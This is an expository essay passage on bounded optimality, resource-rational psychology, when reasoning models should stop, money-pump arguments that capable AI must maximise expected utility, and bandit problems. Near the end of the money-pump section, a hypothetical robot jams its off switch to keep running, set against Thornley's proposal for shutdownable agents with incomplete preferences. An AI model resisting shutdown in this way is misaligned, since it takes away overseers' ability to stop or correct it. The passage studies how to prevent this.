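The best program for a limited machine can also behave differently from an unlimited agent. If two players with unlimited computing power repeat the cooperate-or-defect game from the previous section a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. But the game theorist Abraham Neyman showed that an almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists if each player's memory is small enough compared with the number of rounds.

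### Sorting letters against the clock

The worked example in the 1995 paper is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. More time allows more accurate reading, but if the next letter arrives before the machine has dealt with the current one, the letters jam. The machine can avoid a jam by dropping a letter in a reject bin.

Suppose the machine has two neural networks. The quick one takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time, and the slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A letter scores 1 in the right bin and 0 in the wrong bin or the reject bin. The table gives the expected score per letter for three programs under different kinds of time pressure.

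| Program | Next letter after exactly 4 s | Next letter after exactly 7 s | Each second costs 0.05 | Each second costs 0.10 | Next letter at a random time within 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick network | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Slow network | 0 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

Russell and Subramanian proved that with a known deadline, the machine needs only one network, the most accurate one that finishes in time. It also needs only one when each second of running time lowers the value of the result by the same amount $c$. The machine should then use the network with the highest $q - ct$, where $q$ is the network's accuracy and $t$ is its running time. In this example, the slow network is better as long as $c$ is less than 0.075.

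When the deadline is uncertain, the machine in the model gets a signal when the next letter arrives and acts at once on the best result it has so far. Running the quick network first gives it a result to use if the slower one hasn't finished. There is a 10% chance that the letter arrives before either network has finished, a 50% chance that only the quick one has, and a 40% chance that both have. The expected score is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, well above what either network achieves alone.

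A fallback isn't always worth the time it takes. In a small example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, again with a deadline at a random time within 10 seconds. The 5-second procedure alone scores 0.25 on average, and no sequence beats it.

With many networks, finding the best sequence is a problem in itself. There is always an optimal sequence that runs from the least accurate network to the most accurate, but with 40 networks that still leaves $2^{40}$ candidates, or about a trillion. Their algorithm avoids checking them all by building up the best sequence for each possible finishing time. If network $i$ runs after network $k$ and finishes at time $t$, it adds

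$$(q_i - q_k)\,\big(1 - P_d(t)\big),$$

where $P_d(t)$ is the probability that the deadline has already passed. That is the improvement in accuracy times the chance of getting to use it. In the two-network example, the slow network adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which raises the score from 0.54 to 0.66.

Russell and Subramanian tested this in a simulated sorter with 40 networks and random arrival times. The machine did best when letters came every 10 seconds on average. At that rate, the optimal sequence of networks beat the best single network by about 7% on the same hardware. A common-sense rule picked the network whose running time equalled the average gap between letters, so that it would finish about half the time. This rule did much worse when letters came slowly. In a second test, they kept the average gap at 20 seconds and made the arrivals less regular. The sequence's performance hardly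 changed, but its advantage over the best single network grew.

### How much to relax the standard

Exact bounded optimality is fragile because a slightly faster machine or a little more memory may make a different program the best one. Computer scientists had met the same difficulty in comparing algorithms, so they usually ignore constant factors and ask how running time grows as problems get larger.

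Asymptotic bounded optimality applies this idea to agents. A program meets the standard if, for some constant $k$, its worst-case performance on a machine $k$ times faster is at least as good as that of any other program on the original machine, in all sufficiently complex environments. Another version gives the machine $k$ times the memory. The same $k$ must hold for every rival program. How useful the standard is to a designer depends on $k$, since a program that needs a machine a million times faster is of little practical use.

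Under time pressure, the constant can be small. Suppose a designer knows the best program for any fixed deadline but doesn't know which deadline will apply. The universal program of Russell and Subramanian runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. If the actual deadline falls at time $t$, the first deadline in the series that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and the programs up to and including that one take less than $4t$ in total. On a machine four times faster they finish before $t$, so the result is at least as good as if the designer had known the deadline.

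The universal program still needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program can run until then. If each second of delay makes the result less valuable, someone has to specify what quality is good enough. Russell and Subramanian call this an aspiration level, as Simon did.

### What a computation is worth

The value of a computation is the expected utility of the action the agent will choose after it, minus the expected utility of the action it would choose now, minus the utility lost to the time it takes. For example, the best route for the delivery robot in the first section averages 28 minutes without a traffic report, and a report that is right 90% of the time saves 4.6 minutes. Suppose no report is available, but the robot can make an equally good prediction by analysing traffic records it already holds. If the analysis takes 3 minutes, its value is 4.6 − 3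 = 1.6 minutes. If it takes 5 minutes, its value is −0.4 minutes, and the robot should set off without it.

Valuing computations one at a time can be a mistake. For example, if the 3-minute analysis has two equal halves and the first half alone never changes the route, that half is worth −1.5 minutes by itself. A robot that looks only one step ahead therefore won't start the analysis, even though the whole analysis is worth doing. To value the first step correctly, the robot has to consider what it might compute next, which takes more time.

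This leads to a regress. Before planning its route, the robot should decide whether planning is worth the time. But that decision also takes time, so the robot should first decide whether to make it, and so on. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a rational agent should maximise expected utility, taking into account the time and effort spent deliberating. Russell and Subramanian object that if we apply this rule to each decision separately, finding the best way to deliberate is often harder than solving the original problem.

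Bounded optimality stops the regress by comparing whole programs, so the robot only has to run its program, not prove that it is the best. One program might always analyse the records, another might never do so, and a third might first spend ten seconds estimating whether the analysis will help. Those ten seconds count against the third program like any other delay. If the estimates save more time than they take over the robot's working life, the third program is best. Otherwise, a simpler one is.

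Designers also have limited time to find the program, but they can do the work once, in advance, and use the result for every later decision. Learning can do part of this work. Russell and Subramanian considered a sorter that learns its networks from examples and estimates how accurate they are. If each network is within 2 percentage points of the best possible for its running time, and each estimate is within 1 point of the truth, the learned program's expected score is within 4 points of the optimum. The guarantee assumes that the letters keep coming from the same distribution.

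### People as limited machines

Psychologists have applied the same standard to the human mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, look for the mental procedure, or heuristic, that does best after subtracting the cost of using it:

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \Big),$$

where $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that a given brain can carry out. The cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the time and attention. The researcher describes the problem, lists the mental operations available and what they cost, derives the best procedure, and compares it with what people do. If the two don't match, the researcher may revise the assumptions and try again. Lieder and Griffiths answer the regress in much the same way as the computer scientists. People don't solve this equation in their heads, because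 evolution and learning have mostly solved it for them.

Limited computation may explain some well-known errors. Suppose one of two buttons pays on 70% of trials and the other on the remaining 30%. Pressing the better button every time wins 70% of the time. People often match the odds instead, pressing it on about 70% of trials, which wins only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). They would do this if they imagined a single outcome before each press and bet on it. Edward Vul and colleagues calculated that imagining one outcome per decision is best when acting takes at most three times as long as imagining an outcome. The best number rises when more is at stake, and people do press the better button more often as the prizes grow.

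Lieder and Griffiths review similar explanations for many other biases. Anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay too close to a first guess, could occur because people stop adjusting their guess once further adjustment isn't worth the effort. People also overestimate how often extreme events occur, perhaps because they focus their limited attention on the possibilities that matter most. A model of limited attention by the economist Xavier Gabaix reproduces the distorted probabilities of prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between gambles.

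We could explain away any error as optimal if we were free to choose the penalty for using time or other resources. If a mail sorter uses only its quick network, we can say that the penalty per second must be more than 0.075, and if it uses only the slow one, that the penalty must be less. Either way, we call the sorter optimal without testing whether it is. In a published commentary on the article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs pointed out that the assumed limit changes from one topic to the next: time in decision-making, storage in memory, the number of variables in reasoning. They warned that this invites "just-so" theorizing, and proposed always using the same limit, on how much information a mental process can carry.

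Lieder and Griffiths reply that people do have different kinds of limits, such as a shortage of time and a small working memory. As a safeguard, they propose measuring the limits independently where possible, and otherwise judging a model by how well it predicts behaviour it was not built to explain. They concede that the limits are difficult to measure, which can make such models hard to refute in practice.

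Some research on the best use of limited computation has predicted how people decide, rather than explaining their choices after the fact. In one task, people chose between bets whose payoffs stayed hidden until they clicked on them. A computer searched for the best strategy given the cost of clicking. For low-stakes choices in which one outcome was much more likely than the rest, it found a strategy that psychologists hadn't described before, which was to check only what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this strategy, specifically in the kinds of problems where it is the best one.

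People can also fall short of the theory's standard. When they are paid by results to make a series of judgements about which way most of the dots on a screen are moving, they gather more evidence than they would need for the strategy that earns the most per second. In studies of planning, people's steps matched the optimal strategy about 55% of the time, but they still achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time.

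A second loophole is that researchers can adjust the assumed environment as well as the cost. When the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus cited everyday failures of memory, Lieder and Griffiths answered that a good mechanism can fail in particular cases, and that human memory may suit the environments in which it evolved better than the modern world. Both points are reasonable, but the second allows this adjustment, and nobody can now measure the ancestral environment.

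### When a reasoning model should stop

A reasoning model faces the mail sorter's problem every time it gets a question. Further reasoning takes time and money and may not improve the answer. Overthinking means continuing when the expected improvement is no longer worth the time and money, and underthinking means stopping while it still is.

Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents, 1,000 tokens of reasoning cost 1 cent, and a model that has written 1,000 tokens could write 2,000 more. The accuracies below are invented for illustration.

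| Question | Accuracy after 1,000 tokens | Accuracy after 3,000 tokens | Expected gain | Cost | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 0.1 cents | 2 cents | −1.9 cents |
| Middling | 40% | 70% | 3 cents | 2 cents | +1 cent |
| Nearly hopeless | 2% | 3% | 0.1 cents | 2 cents | −1.9 cents |

Reasoning is most valuable where it is most likely to change a wrong answer into a right one, which is often on questions of medium difficulty. A model that thinks longest about the hardest questions would waste its effort on the last of the three. The stakes matter too. If a right answer is worth $5, each percentage point of added accuracy is worth 5 cents, and the model should keep reasoning on all three.

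A model doesn't learn this trade-off from the usual training reward. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, using more tokens doesn't lower it, so the best policy is the most accurate one, however long it takes. On the figures above, training would favour 3,000 tokens for every question. A developer can limit the length, which works like the sorter's fixed deadline, or subtract a small amount from the reward for each token, which works like a fixed penalty per second. With a penalty per token, training could in principle find a good stopping rule, much as evolution may have done for people. But if the penalty is too large for the stakes, the model will learn to think too little.

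These arguments are about what training rewards, and a learned policy may behave differently. To find out, we would need to stop a model at several points on the same question and measure how its accuracy changes. Comparing its long answers with its short ones is not enough, because hard questions tend to produce both more reasoning and more mistakes. Wrong answers could therefore be longer on average even if every extra token helped.

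Stopping matters more when a model works as an agent and can keep acting for hours. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists runaway resource consumption among the recurring failures of deployed agents and attributes these failures partly to the underlying software. An operating system can limit a program's time and memory, but it has no information about the program's goal or whether continuing is worth the resources, so it will cut off an agent that is one step from finishing as readily as one that is making no progress.

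## The money pump, and whether capable agents must maximise expected utility

AIXI is defined as an expected-utility maximiser. People and language models are not, but a well-known argument concludes that any sufficiently capable agent will behave like one, because an agent with incoherent preferences will sometimes pay and get nothing in return.

### Sixty dollars for the same contract

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic in 1955 who is considering three possible contracts. A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank is worth more to them than $500. But they also prefer C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

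The academic holds contract A. The dean offers to swap it for C for a $20 bribe, and the academic accepts. The academic then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the cycle. An agent that can be exploited in this way is called a money pump.

Ordinary preferences can produce such a cycle. In another of Gustafsson's examples, a coffee drinker can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and so prefers one lump to two and two to three, to keep their sugar intake down. But they can taste the difference between one lump and three, and they prefer three because it's sweeter.

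An agent that foresees the whole scheme can escape it. The academic knows that once they hold B, they will pay to get A back, so swapping C for B would leave them with A and $60 poorer. They would rather stop at C. They therefore make the first swap and refuse the second, having paid $20 for a contract they prefer to A.

A cleverer dean can exploit this foresight. The dean first asks for $20 to end the meeting and leave the academic with contract A. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer a free swap of A for B, and if they refuse that too, a free swap of A for C. The academic reasons backwards. They would accept C at the last offer, so refusing B would mean getting C, and they would accept B because they prefer it to C. Refusing to pay would therefore mean getting B, and they prefer A to B even after paying $20. So they pay $20 to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing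 every offer. Gustafsson shows that a longer version of the scheme can extract more than a million dollars, as long as small changes in wealth don't disturb the cycle of preferences.

### From money pumps to expected utility

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned this into a claim about AI. In *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he argued that any agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation, meaning that it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, developed the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

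Yudkowsky's version does not require a swindler. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 1 orange and 5 apples, three fewer than she started with. This is a dominated choice, meaning that another available choice would have left her better off by her own preferences. She lost apples because she valued an orange at four apples in the first trade but at two or three in the others.

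The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives. An administrator who buys a $1,000,000 transplant that saves one life, and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three, could have bought the machine instead, saved two more people and had $900,000 left. If no other way of spending the budget would save more lives, the administrator's choices must be consistent with some price per life, apart from complications with purchases too big for the budget. The administrator may never have thought of a price and may find the idea offensive.

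Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But if a machine is much more capable than we are, we probably won't be able to spot the mistakes it still makes, so it will look coherent to us.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three claims:

1. An agent that violates any of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms is open to a money pump.
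2. Highly capable AI systems will not be open to money pumps.
3. Knowing that a system behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

If the first two claims are true, highly capable systems satisfy the axioms, and the theorem then implies that they maximise expected utility. The third, if true, would make this conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three but thinks a weaker claim holds in each case.

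### A utility function for twitching

The third claim runs into an objection that the AI researcher Rohin Shah made in 2018. Take any policy at all, and define

$$U(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far. The policy earns a point at every step, and any other policy earns less, so the policy maximises this utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch is therefore a perfect expected-utility maximiser.

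The construction needs an adjustment if the robot's run can end early. Suppose its policy is to roll off a table at step 3, which destroys it, and it could otherwise twitch for ten steps. Following the policy earns three points. Staying on the table at step 3 forfeits one point but earns the other nine, so the policy is no longer optimal. We can fix this by awarding no points once the robot departs from the policy.

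Even paying into a money pump can be rational on this view. Bales points out that an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get the apple back may simply want a different food at each time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this with a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home, which doesn't mean the airline has exploited the traveller.

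So the conclusion has very little content until somebody limits what utility may depend on. If utility depends only on the final contract and bank balance, and more money is better, no utility function can explain paying $60 to go from A back to A, but if it may depend on the whole history, some utility function always can. Allowing only final states is too strict, because people reasonably care about what happens along the way, such as keeping promises and seeing Paris. Yudkowsky assumes limits in his examples, since Alice's trades are a mistake only if she wants more of each fruit. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. This rule is sensible for judging whether an agent is rational, but less useful for predicting what a machine will do, because a machine may care about things that no rational agent should.

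Shah himself expects people to build goal-directed systems, meaning ones whose behaviour is well predicted by assuming that they act to bring about some outcome. He expects this because people want such systems, not because the theorem implies it. Some critics reply that training would never leave a utility function for twitching in place, because reinforcement learning usually scores results and penalises running in circles. This is quite plausible, but it is also a claim about how people build AI, and Shah's point was that the argument needs such a claim in addition to the theorem.

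Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, accepted Shah's central argument but thought it missed Yudkowsky's point. Kosoy read him as claiming only that if an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it. Kosoy agreed that we learn little from this without further constraints, and thought the next task was to find better assumptions for studying goal-directed agents. Shah had suggested looking for AI designs that are not goal-directed. Kosoy was sceptical, because defending the world against a dangerous AI would probably take a powerful goal-directed system.

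Ronny Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected-utility maximiser. This separates the chess program from the twitching robot, even though both maximise some utility function. We can predict the robot with a very short program that prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and searched for the action whose consequences best matched the robot's supposed utility function would be much longer and no more accurate. With a chess program, it is usually easier to ask which move would help it win than to trace its code.

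Shah objected that "best" depends on who is predicting. Some people predict their laptops best by treating them as if they had goals, but that gives them no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez's other version of the test, which uses the shortest program that predicts the system, depends much less on the observer but is much harder to apply, since nobody can search through all the programs. Later work has produced more practical measures of goal-directedness.

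### How much pressure there is to be coherent

Katja Grace accepts that any behaviour *could* be coherent, but argues that coherence can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer can always invent preferences that fit what an agent does. The agent may have real preferences, though, and if those conflict, something is likely to change.

In Grace's example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than they had at $5. The program may like this exact sequence of purchases, but if it wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently each time, it is failing by its own standards. It may then correct itself, its developers may correct it, or a more consistent competitor may replace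 it. Grace expects the resulting program to have much the same aims and waste less. Fixing the inconsistency seems unlikely to give it an unrelated aim, such as twitching.

Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is. It has not made people coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarises earlier research that found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations of language models. Levine makes a similarly cautious claim, that competition may over time select against agents who pay to go round a cycle.

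Bales points out that some institutions have survived fierce competition while remaining open to money pumps. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's majority preferences form the same cycle as the academic's. Companies presumably keep majority voting because hardly anyone exploits the cycle, or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

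An AI system might be in the same position. To exploit a cycle, someone has to know about it, want to exploit it, and have the right things to trade. People usually lose money to one another through lies, threats or trades with someone better informed, and removing the cycle would not protect the system from any of these. Removing it also takes effort and computing power that could be used elsewhere. If a system loses $60 to a money pump once in a million decisions, a check that prevents this is worth at most 0.006 cents per decision. By the standard of bounded optimality from the last section, the best program for a given machine may well leave the cycle in. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that an agent with limited computing power may be able to satisfy the axioms only by giving up what it originally wanted.

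An AI system with cyclic preferences may have a reason not to remove the cycle when it builds a successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and it builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse.

Given these arguments, Bales claims only that training will push AI systems towards approximating agents that nobody can money-pump, mostly in situations the systems are likely to meet. This weaker claim seems about right, but it is far from showing that a capable system will satisfy four axioms over all possible lotteries.

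### Options an agent cannot rank

The remaining claim is that violating any of the axioms opens an agent to a money pump. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem shows this, although writers on AI had appealed to "coherence theorems" for years. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both start from axioms and do not mention dominated choices. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does concern dominated choices, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

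"Dutch book" arguments start from sure losses. Someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails, so they pay $1.30 for a certain $1. But this only shows that their probabilities should add up to 100%, and it doesn't constrain their preferences.

Shah replied that a theorem of the kind Thornley wanted is easy to prove if we assume completeness, and that informal summaries of theorems often leave out an assumption. The two largely agreed about the mathematics. The remaining question is whether a capable agent's preferences must be complete.

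*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. An agent violates completeness if it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. We can distinguish this from indifference by slightly improving one option. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of $10 will choose the first if we add a dollar to it. But in an example of Thornley's, someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album still can't rank them when a dollar is added to the egg.

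One way to model such an agent is to give it several utility functions and let it prefer one option to another only when every function ranks that option higher. If one function values the egg at 100 and the album at 50, and another values the egg at 50 and the album at 100, adding a dollar to either option won't make both functions rank the same option higher.

A forced choice hides any gap in a person's preferences, because the person has to pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that the raters whose preferences developers use to align AI usually face such a choice, which can make a perfectly rational rater look irrational.

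The money pump against an agent with such a gap, which Gustafsson calls the Single-Souring Money Pump, has two steps. The agent starts with the egg and can swap it for the album. If it does, it can then pay $1 to swap back. It prefers neither option at either step, so it may well accept both offers and end up with the egg and a dollar less, but it doesn't have to. If it tosses a coin each time, it keeps the egg half the time, ends up with the album a quarter of the time, and loses the dollar a quarter of the time.

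Thornley proposed that an agent should never take an option worse than one it turned down earlier, which removes even this risk. Under this rule, an agent that has given up the egg cannot then accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. This doesn't require it to act against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley also proved that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent preferred B to C, but the rule forced it to take C because it had already turned down an option A that it preferred to B. By transitivity, it would also prefer A to C. It would then have turned down A for a choice between two worse options, which an agent with foresight wouldn't have done.

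The proof fails if the agent can't foresee its trades. If an agent turns down $100 for a sealed box, and the box turns out to offer a choice between $50 and $20, the rule forbids both options. Thornley first answered that we should blame such a loss on the agent's ignorance, not its preferences. He later became less confident that we can assume an AI will know its trades in advance, and real agents usually don't.

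A simpler rule is to swap only for something strictly better, which would make the agent keep the egg in the example above. But suppose the agent is offered the album for its egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. It refuses the first offer and so misses the extra dollar. To avoid that, it has to compare whole plans and rule out keeping the egg, since another plan leads to the egg and a dollar. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Petersen (2023) has since worked out a formal rule for sequences of choices that protects agents with incomplete preferences from every money pump.

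### Whether past refusals should matter

Gustafsson thinks rational agents can't use a rule like Thornley's, because only the options still open should affect a choice. When the agent is deciding whether to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, the egg without the fee is no longer on offer, so in Gustafsson's view it shouldn't matter that the agent once turned it down.

He does think that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid the two-step pump by being careful at the start. Giving up the egg can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg, and might lead to the egg minus a dollar. It should therefore refuse the first swap. But Gustafsson then designed a pump that exploits this caution. In dollars, the agent holds the egg and gets up to four offers, each of which ends the game if it accepts:

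| Offer | If the agent accepts | What a cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg, minus $1 | Accepts |
| 2 | Egg, minus $2 | Might do either |
| 3 | Album | Accepts |
| 4 | Album, minus $1 | Might do either |

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. At the fourth offer, a careful agent can't rank its options, so it might take the album minus $1. At the third, it can have the album with no fee. Refusing might leave it with the album minus $1 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it would accept. The second offer is therefore a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, which it can't rank. At the first, refusing might leave it with the egg minus $2 and could not lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus $1. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays $1 to keep an egg it already had.

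An agent that follows Thornley's rule avoids this. If it refuses the egg minus $1, it won't later accept the egg minus $2, and if it refuses the album, it won't later accept the album minus $1. It can refuse the first offer and still end up with the egg or the album without losing any money.

The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent's past refusals may affect its choices. Whether rationality allows this is hard to settle, but Gustafsson's argument seems weaker as a prediction about machines, since a machine can store a list of what it has refused and could be trained to use it. Using the list takes memory and planning, so an agent with little of either might be better off with a fixed ranking. Bales nevertheless suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works for modelling how an AI will behave.

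Does an agent that follows the rule really have complete preferences after all? Within one sequence of offers, it behaves as if it did. Once it has given up the egg for the album, it treats the album as better than the egg minus a dollar. On another day, though, it might start with a straight choice between those two and take the egg minus a dollar. No utility function over the items and the money explains both days, because it would have to value the egg minus a dollar at least as highly as the egg. If the agent never forgot a refusal, more and more of its gaps would close, in an order that depended on which offers happened to come first. (A utility function over whole histories could still fit everything it does, as Shah showed, but that is true of any agent.)

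Completeness matters for the other axioms too, because Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence assume it, though his pump against cycles does not. Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any chance of some terrible outcome, whether the chance is 10% or one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but it isn't a certain loss, because the agent gets rid of the risk in return.

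Researchers can still assume that an AI maximises expected utility and see what follows. Tarsney (2025) does this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, but calls the assumption substantive and doubts that money-pump arguments justify it.

### Gaps by design

Thornley has since proposed training AI systems to have incomplete preferences so that they won't resist being shut down. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) suggests giving an agent preferences only between histories of the same length. It would prefer a good day's work to a bad one, but would have no preference between running until noon and running until evening. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is.

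Suppose a robot will earn 4 points if someone switches it off at noon and 10 if it runs until evening, and the two are equally likely. It can jam its off switch, which loses it one point but raises its chance of running until evening to 90%. An ordinary maximiser jams the switch because that raises its average score from 7 points to 8.4 (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9). Thornley's agent compares 4 with 3 if the day ends at noon, and 10 with 9 if it ends in the evening. Jamming the switch is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves it alone.

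If Omohundro and Yudkowsky were right that agents come to satisfy all the axioms as they become more capable, a robot like this would tend to lose its indifference to the switch. But if a rule like Thornley's or Petersen's is enough to protect it from money pumps, it could keep the gaps in its preferences without wasting anything.

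## Bandit problems, where a learned policy can be checked against the known optimum

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among options whose payoff rates it doesn't know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine, so researchers call the options arms and each choice a pull. A doctor choosing between two new treatments for one patient after another faces a bandit problem. Each pull brings a reward and some evidence about that arm, but no evidence about the others. The agent therefore has to divide its pulls between exploring arms it knows little about and exploiting the arm that looks best so far.

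The last section was about what a capable agent would do in principle. In a bandit problem, the experimenter sets the goal, and Bayes' rule fixes what the agent should believe after each pull. In simple cases, a computer can also work out the best policy, so we can check the agent's choices against it.

### Three pulls left, or four

Suppose arm A pays out 60% of the time, and the agent knows this. Arm B's rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Each payout is worth one point. By Bayes' rule, after $s$ payouts and $f$ failures, the agent should expect B to pay at a rate of

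$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}.$$

That is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one payout and 1/3 after one failure.

With one pull left, the agent should choose A. With more pulls left, trying B first yields 0.1 fewer points on average for that pull (0.5 instead of 0.6), but it may reveal a better arm. The agent pulls B again if it succeeds and otherwise goes back to A for the rest of the game.

If the agent has three pulls and the first is a payout from B, two pulls remain. The next pull of B pays with probability 2/3. If it pays, B's expected rate rises to 3/4 and the agent stays with B. If it doesn't, the rate falls to 1/2 and the agent switches to A. The two remaining pulls are worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367 points, compared with 1.2 from pulling A twice. With four pulls, the same calculation has one more step.

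| | Three pulls left | Four pulls left |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trying B once | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Gain on later pulls if B pays | 0.167 | 0.267 |
| Expected gain (B pays half the time) | 0.083 | 0.133 |
| Total from A throughout | 1.800 | 2.400 |
| Total from trying B first | 1.783 | 2.433 |

So the agent should stay with A when it has three pulls left and try B when it has four. Its beliefs are the same in both cases, but with four pulls it has more time to use what it learns.

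An agent that explores optimally can still miss the better arm. With four pulls left, it drops B after a single failure and never returns to it. In 8% of games, B is the better arm but fails on its first pull, so the agent abandons it, which is the right choice given what the agent knows.

### The Gittins index and two simpler rules

The break-even success rate for A, at which either arm is an equally good first pull, rises with the number of pulls left. It is 50% with one pull left, 55.6% with two, 59.1% with three and 61.6% with four. A's actual rate of 60% lies between the last two figures, so the best choice is A with three pulls left and the other arm with four.

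The Gittins index is a break-even rate of this kind for a game that never ends but in which later rewards count for less. The statistician John Gittins showed that the agent can calculate each arm's index from that arm's record alone, and that always pulling the arm with the highest index is optimal. This greatly reduces the computation, because the agent never has to plan for combinations of results across arms. Few other problems allow such a shortcut. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) explain in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* that exact planning of this kind is usually intractable even in very simple environments.

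Most programs therefore use simpler rules. The upper confidence bound rule, or UCB, adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average. In the version that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use in *When Greedy Wins*, an arm's score is

$$\text{average reward} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n}},$$

where $t$ is the number of pulls so far, $n$ is the number of those that went to this arm, and $C$ sets the size of the bonus. With $C = 0.5$, an arm that averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls scores 0.71, and one that averaged 0.5 over 4 pulls scores 1.04, so the program pulls the less familiar arm. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps growing with $t$, so the program eventually comes back to every arm.

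Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, draws one plausible payoff rate for each arm from the agent's current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. In the example above, the draw for B exceeds 60% four times in ten, so the agent would start with B that often. It would do so even with one pull left, when exploring is pointless. Over long games, both rules come close to the best possible regret.

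### Networks that learned the optimal policy

An agent can learn these rules without anyone programming them in. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks with memory on a long series of two-armed bandits. Each game lasted 20 pulls and used newly drawn payoff rates that the network never saw. Training rewarded the network for its total discounted payoff. The network's weights stayed fixed during each game, so it could keep track of the arms only in its memory. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network learns a way of learning.

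After 100 million training steps, the networks earned almost exactly as much as a program that followed the Gittins index. The index is optimal only for an endless game, but it should be very close to optimal for 20 pulls with this discount. The networks also did well in games of 30 pulls, longer than any they had trained on. Ten separate training runs all produced nearly the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared the network's memory with an optimal agent's. When each of two arms either gives a reward or doesn't, an optimal agent needs to remember only four numbers, the counts of successes and failures for each arm. The researchers trained a second network to translate the first network's memory into these counts. An optimal agent acting on the translated counts earned almost the same rewards as the original network. Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably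 because the networks also stored irrelevant information, such as the order of the results.

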